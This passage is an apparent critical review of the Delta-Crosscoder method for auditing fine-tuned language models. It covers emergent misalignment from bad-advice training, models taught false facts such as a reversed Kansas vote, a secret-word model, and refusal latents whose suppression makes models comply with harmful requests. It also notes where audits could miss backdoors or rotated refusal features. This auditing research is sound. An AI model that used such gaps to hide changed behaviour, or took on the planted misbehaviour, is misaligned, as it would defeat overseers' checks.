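Autoencoders trained on the activation difference alone largely avoid the problem. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, found that one with only 2,304 latents closed 82% of the gap to the chat model's predictions. But these autoencoders can't show how much of a refusal signal is left after an attack. Delta-Crosscoder reconstructs both models' activations and is also trained to explain the difference between them.

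### The delta loss and the reserved latents

Let $\delta$ be the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's on the same token, and let $D^{\mathrm{ft}}$ and $D^{\mathrm{orig}}$ be the crosscoder's decoder matrices for the two models. With latent activations $z$, the crosscoder implicitly predicts a difference of $(D^{\mathrm{ft}} - D^{\mathrm{orig}})z$. Kassem and colleagues penalise the error in this prediction, but only let some of the latents contribute to it:

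$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \left\lVert \delta - (D^{\mathrm{ft}} - D^{\mathrm{orig}}) \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_{\Delta} \end{bmatrix} \right\rVert_2^2$$

Delta-Crosscoder makes 20% of the dictionary's latents shared and reserves the other 80%, whose activations are $z_{\Delta}$, for differences. The zero in the formula masks the shared latents. Suppose the true difference is (0, 1.2), and a reserved latent is active at 2 with decoder vectors (1, 0) in the original model and (1, 0.5) in the fine-tuned one. The latent predicts a difference of 2 × (0, 0.5) = (0, 1), which leaves a loss of 0.04. If this latent were shared, the mask would remove its prediction and the loss would be 1.44.

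The two groups also have separate sparsity budgets, so reserved latents don't compete with shared ones for active slots. The published settings seem to allow 400 active shared latents and 200 active reserved latents on an average token. In a dictionary of 20,480 latents, the average shared latent would then be active on about 10% of tokens and the average reserved latent on about 1%. Smaller shared groups left more latents dead.

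The full objective adds the delta loss to the usual terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{recon}} + \lambda_s\,\mathrm{sparsity}(z) + \lambda_{\Delta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}, \qquad \lambda_{\Delta} = 0.005$$

It is unclear how much the delta loss does at this weight. If $e^{\mathrm{orig}}$ and $e^{\mathrm{ft}}$ are the two reconstruction errors, the ordinary loss already contains a term for the difference between them:

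$$\lVert e^{\mathrm{orig}} \rVert^2 + \lVert e^{\mathrm{ft}} \rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert e^{\mathrm{orig}} + e^{\mathrm{ft}} \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert e^{\mathrm{ft}} - e^{\mathrm{orig}} \rVert^2$$

When shared latents have the same decoder vector in both models, as in Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' design, the last term is half the delta loss. Adding 0.005 would then raise the delta loss's weight from 0.5 to 0.505. Kassem and colleagues report that larger weights damaged reconstruction and smaller ones made the method less sensitive, so their code may scale the terms differently, or their shared latents may have separate decoders. They never remove one component at a time, so the reserved latents, the separate budgets or the training text could be responsible for most of the improvement.

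### Paired answers from both models

A crosscoder can learn only from differences that occur in its training text. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and then ran both models on every prompt with its answer. Both models therefore read any reckless answers the fine-tuned model wrote, and their activations should differ most where fine-tuning changed how a model processes such text.

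These answers supply about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest come from web pages, ordinary chat conversations and, where available, the fine-tuning data itself. An auditor can produce the paired answers with just the two models, but they help only if the changed behaviour appears on ordinary prompts. A well-made backdoor would leave almost no sign in them. None of the ten test models has a hidden trigger, so the tests don't cover this case.

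### Ten models and three latents each

Six of the models, three each from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. Two Llama 3.2 models learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one claiming that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban that they rejected. The other two are a Gemma 2 9B model that plays the guessing game with the secret word "gold" and a cat-loving Qwen2.5 7B model like the one in the lens study. Kassem and colleagues describe the Llama 3.2 models as having 8 billion parameters, but the dictionary size for these models fits the 1-billion version.

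They trained a crosscoder on a middle layer of each pair, then tested it as follows:

1. Rank the reserved latents by relative decoder norm, here one model's share of the summed decoder lengths, and keep the top three.
2. Steer the fine-tuned model with each of them, in both directions, on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
3. Steer the original model in the same way.
4. Read the texts that most activate the latent.

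The paper's formula for the norm measures the original model's share, so ranking by it would put the latents strongest in the original model at the top. The researchers presumably ranked by the fine-tuned model's share instead.

On the false-fact models, one latent accounted for most of the effect. The original cake model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed after positive steering. Neither of the two latents in the guessing-game model made it reveal its word. The first made it cautious and inclined to refuse. The second made it talk in riddles, although that latent's top texts contained "gold". On the cat-loving model, steering had weak effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals. Steering the original model there produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

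### A misalignment latent and a refusal latent

The crosscoders for the bad-advice models consistently showed two strong latents. The first is most active on harmful or exploitative conversations, and its top tokens in the published example concern sexual role-play, manipulation and cryptocurrency. Steering the aligned model towards this latent made it give misaligned answers, which it otherwise did not. Steering the attacked model towards it increased misalignment further. Steering the attacked model away from it reduced misalignment, but by less than steering towards it increased misalignment in the aligned model. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the latent mainly amplifies harmful answers. Redundancy, as in the persona studies, would also explain why lowering one latent doesn't fully repair the model.

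In the medical models, steering towards the misalignment latent often produced risky financial suggestions or general harm rather than bad medical advice, so the latent seems to represent more than the subject of the training examples. It also seems to combine several kinds of misbehaviour, because a larger dictionary of about 114,000 latents had about six related latents for distinct harmful behaviours, where the smaller dictionary had one or two. The cosine similarity between the financial Qwen model's misalignment latent and a separately computed persona vector was only about 0.17.

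The second latent is most active on harmful requests followed by refusals, with top tokens such as "sorry", "cannot" and "guidelines". Its effects were similar in the aligned and attacked models:

| Steering | Misalignment latent | Refusal latent |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, towards the latent | Gives misaligned answers | Refuses even harmless requests |
| Attacked model, towards the latent | More misaligned answers | Refuses even harmless requests |
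| Attacked model, away from the latent | Fewer misaligned answers | Complies with harmful requests |

The refusal test used nine harmful and four harmless prompts, so a single answer changes the refusal rate by 11 percentage points on the harmful set or 25 on the harmless set. Four of the nine harmful prompts are requests for sexual content, which limits what can be concluded about dangerous instructions.

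Kassem and colleagues conclude that bad-advice training also changes refusal. The steering results don't establish this, because steering can switch refusal on and off even in models that haven't been attacked. The evidence for a change is that the refusal latent ranks near the top by decoder norm. This probably means that refusal-related text moves the attacked model further along the refusal direction than the aligned model, whereas Vetter and colleagues found that refusal latents became less active after bad-advice training. Their test prompts were not harmful requests, so both results could be true. But Kassem and colleagues don't say whether the attack strengthened or weakened refusal.

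One of the guessing-game model's top latents also made the model refuse, even though its training had nothing to do with harm. Training a model to keep a secret could cause this, or refusal latents could rank highly after many kinds of fine-tuning. Distinguishing these explanations would require a control model trained on good advice.

### Ten successes against six, five and four

Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' crosscoder, which has designated shared latents, and with Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder at two sparsity levels. A method succeeded on a model if it found a latent that passed the steering test and had relevant top texts. The table counts the successes that Kassem and colleagues list.

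| Fine-tuned models | Number | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad advice, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing game | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Love of cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The paper's discussion of reliability reports four successes for the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents, while the list implies five. The mismatch hardly affects the ranking, but it raises the method's reported failure rate from 50% to 60%.

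Three of Delta-Crosscoder's four additional successes over the next best method come from the Llama bad-advice models. These were fine-tuned from the same aligned model on similar data, so they are closer to one independent result than to three. The older crosscoders had no difficulty with the Qwen versions, and nobody has explained why Llama is harder. Differences in how well the dictionaries trained may be part of the reason. On the Llama models, 8% to 9% of Delta-Crosscoder's latents were dead, compared with 14% to 16% for the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents.

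Delta-Crosscoder doesn't always have fewer dead latents than the BatchTopK crosscoder. On the cat-loving model, 64.2% of its latents were dead, against 8.3% for the BatchTopK crosscoder. Steering also worked least well on this model.

### Comparison with the Activation Difference Lens

To compare Delta-Crosscoder with the lens, Kassem and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the five texts that most activated a latent and two steered answers, one from each end of the range. GPT-5.2 had to infer what the model had been fine-tuned to do without asking the model any questions. The researchers scored the results from 1 to 5 on the lens study's rubric and compared them with the lens's best published score for each type of model.

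The two methods had comparable scores on bad advice and false facts, and both had perfect scores on the guessing game. The lens did better on the cat-loving model, perhaps because its agent could ask the model further questions. Kassem and colleagues claim to substantially outperform baselines in the abstract of the version presented at ICLR 2026, but in the longer version they limit that claim to methods based on sparse autoencoders.

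Using the lens's best scores favours the lens, but other parts of the comparison favour Delta-Crosscoder. GPT-5.2 received only material from a latent that the researchers had already validated, whereas an auditor would start with three candidates without knowing which one mattered. The latent's top texts can also come from the fine-tuning data, which the default training mix includes. For example, the cat-loving model's top latent responded to number patterns that closely matched the model's fine-tuning sequences. A language model given part of the fine-tuning data has a much easier task than one given only the lens's output on unrelated web text.

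Kassem and colleagues also present their method as faster than the alternatives because it needs no interactive agent and no search over 1,000 latents, but this comparison leaves out training. Each new pair of models requires generating 200,000 answers and training a crosscoder on 200 million tokens. The lens needs no training, and OpenAI's search could reuse one dictionary for every attacked version of GPT-4o.

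### False positives that are really misses

Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% to 60% for the older crosscoders. These figures are the share of models on which a method found no valid latent, which makes them false-negative rates. A false positive would be a latent that a method wrongly attributes to fine-tuning. The reported rate doesn't measure such errors, since a method that flagged every latent in its dictionary would score 0%.

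Their results on individual latents are closer to the usual meaning of a false alarm. They say that in most cases only the highest-ranked latent caused the fine-tuned behaviour and the other candidates had no systematic effect. If so, up to two of the three latents that the method selects are false alarms. Three latents are still few enough to check by hand, and far fewer than OpenAI's 1,000. They also report that latents further down the ranking had no effect, but not how many they tested. Their steering procedure uses strengths of up to 200 in either direction but, unlike those of Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues, sets no limit on incoherent answers.

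### The null test

To check that the method doesn't produce false differences, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative decoder norms of the reserved latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that a latent's decoder vectors have the same length in both models. No latent passed the steering test.

This is a useful check for errors in the training procedure, but an easy one, because the two copies have the same activations on every token, so $\delta$ is always zero and there is no difference to misread. An audit will nearly always involve real differences, most of them harmless, and this check does not test whether the method can separate those from the ones that matter.

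A control model trained on good medical advice would test this, since a reliable method should not flag any of that model's top latents as evidence of misalignment. Some false alarms are likely, because Arditi and Chen found that persona latents also rose after training on good advice, and Petrowitsch and colleagues found false alarms in backdoor detection when they used controls.

All ten models also come from the families used to evaluate the lens. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* attributes the readable traces in those families to uniform training data. Nobody has published a test of Delta-Crosscoder on models whose fine-tuning data included a large share of unrelated text. The paired answers might help with such models if they still misbehave on ordinary prompts.

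### Training without the fine-tuning data

The method doesn't require the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor would rarely have. Kassem and colleagues therefore repeated the training without it for emergent misalignment and the Kansas abortion claim. The misalignment run again produced refusal directions, harmful behaviour and risky financial advice, with some exaggerated role-play. This is the best evidence that the paired answers and general text are enough. However, Kassem and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with the lens on these crosscoders.

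The Kansas result is less reassuring. The fine-tuned model claimed that voters had approved the ban "even under negative steering", which had suppressed those claims when the fine-tuning data was in the mix. If steering in either direction produces the same claim, the latent doesn't control it in the way the method assumes. In the original model, positive steering produced claims that voters had approved the ban, and negative steering produced claims that they had rejected it.

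The appendix also gives the highest relative norm in these runs as 52.5, which is almost certainly meant to be 0.525, since the scale ends at 1. Kassem and colleagues call it comparable to the norms in the runs with fine-tuning data. At 0.525, the fine-tuned model's decoder vector is about 10% longer than the original model's, compared with about 2% longer for the most extreme latent in the null test. The separation from the null test is real but small, and such a latent would score 0.55 on Minder and colleagues' scale and count as shared.

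Length may not be the right thing to rank by, though. In the same runs, the cosine similarity between a latent's two decoder vectors was typically near 0.2, and for many latents near zero. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.2 are about 1.26 apart, so a latent can have almost the same length in both models and still add very different vectors to their activations. Some of these latents may have barely trained and kept their random starting directions. Others could be rotations, like the redirected features that Sinha and colleagues describe. Ranking by length misses both, and an attack that rotated a refusal feature without shortening it could leave the top three latents unchanged.
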